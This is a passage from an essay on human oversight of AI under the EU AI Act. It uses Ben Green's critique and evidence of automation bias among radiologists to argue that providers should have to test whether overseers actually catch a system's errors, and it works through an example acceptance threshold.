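In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green compared what 41 policies expect of people with the research on what people can do. He concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies ask of them. He argues that the policies then do harm, because they make faulty systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the people overseeing them.

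Green was writing about government decisions, such as those on benefits and bail, but the objection also applies to Article 14. Under the article, overseers should "remain aware" of automation bias. A radiologist can know about the bias and still accept a wrong suggestion, as many probably did in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. A provider could satisfy a weak reading of the article with a warning in the manual and a stop button.

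The best reply is that a rule can require proof of the abilities it relies on. Green himself proposes much the same, that an agency should have to show that evidence supports its planned form of oversight before it uses an algorithm. Article 9 of the AI Act may already provide a basis for this. It requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and regulators or standards bodies could set some of those thresholds for the overseer and the system together.

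For a diagnostic aid, such a threshold might be that doctors accept no more than 20 per cent of its wrong answers in a test with realistic cases. If they accepted 10 of 100 independent wrong answers, the 95 per cent upper bound on the acceptance rate would be about 16 per cent, so the aid would pass. The radiologists in the mammography experiment would have failed by a wide margin at every level of experience.

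A manufacturer of medical software could easily run a test like this. It would expose oversight that clearly does not work, but it would not prove that the aid is safe, since doctors may be less careful in everyday practice than in a study. The rule would also have to specify what happens when oversight fails the test. If ordinary drivers cannot catch a car's errors in a fair test, the manufacturer should no longer be allowed to count the driver as a safeguard, and would have to make the car safe enough without one or keep it off those roads.
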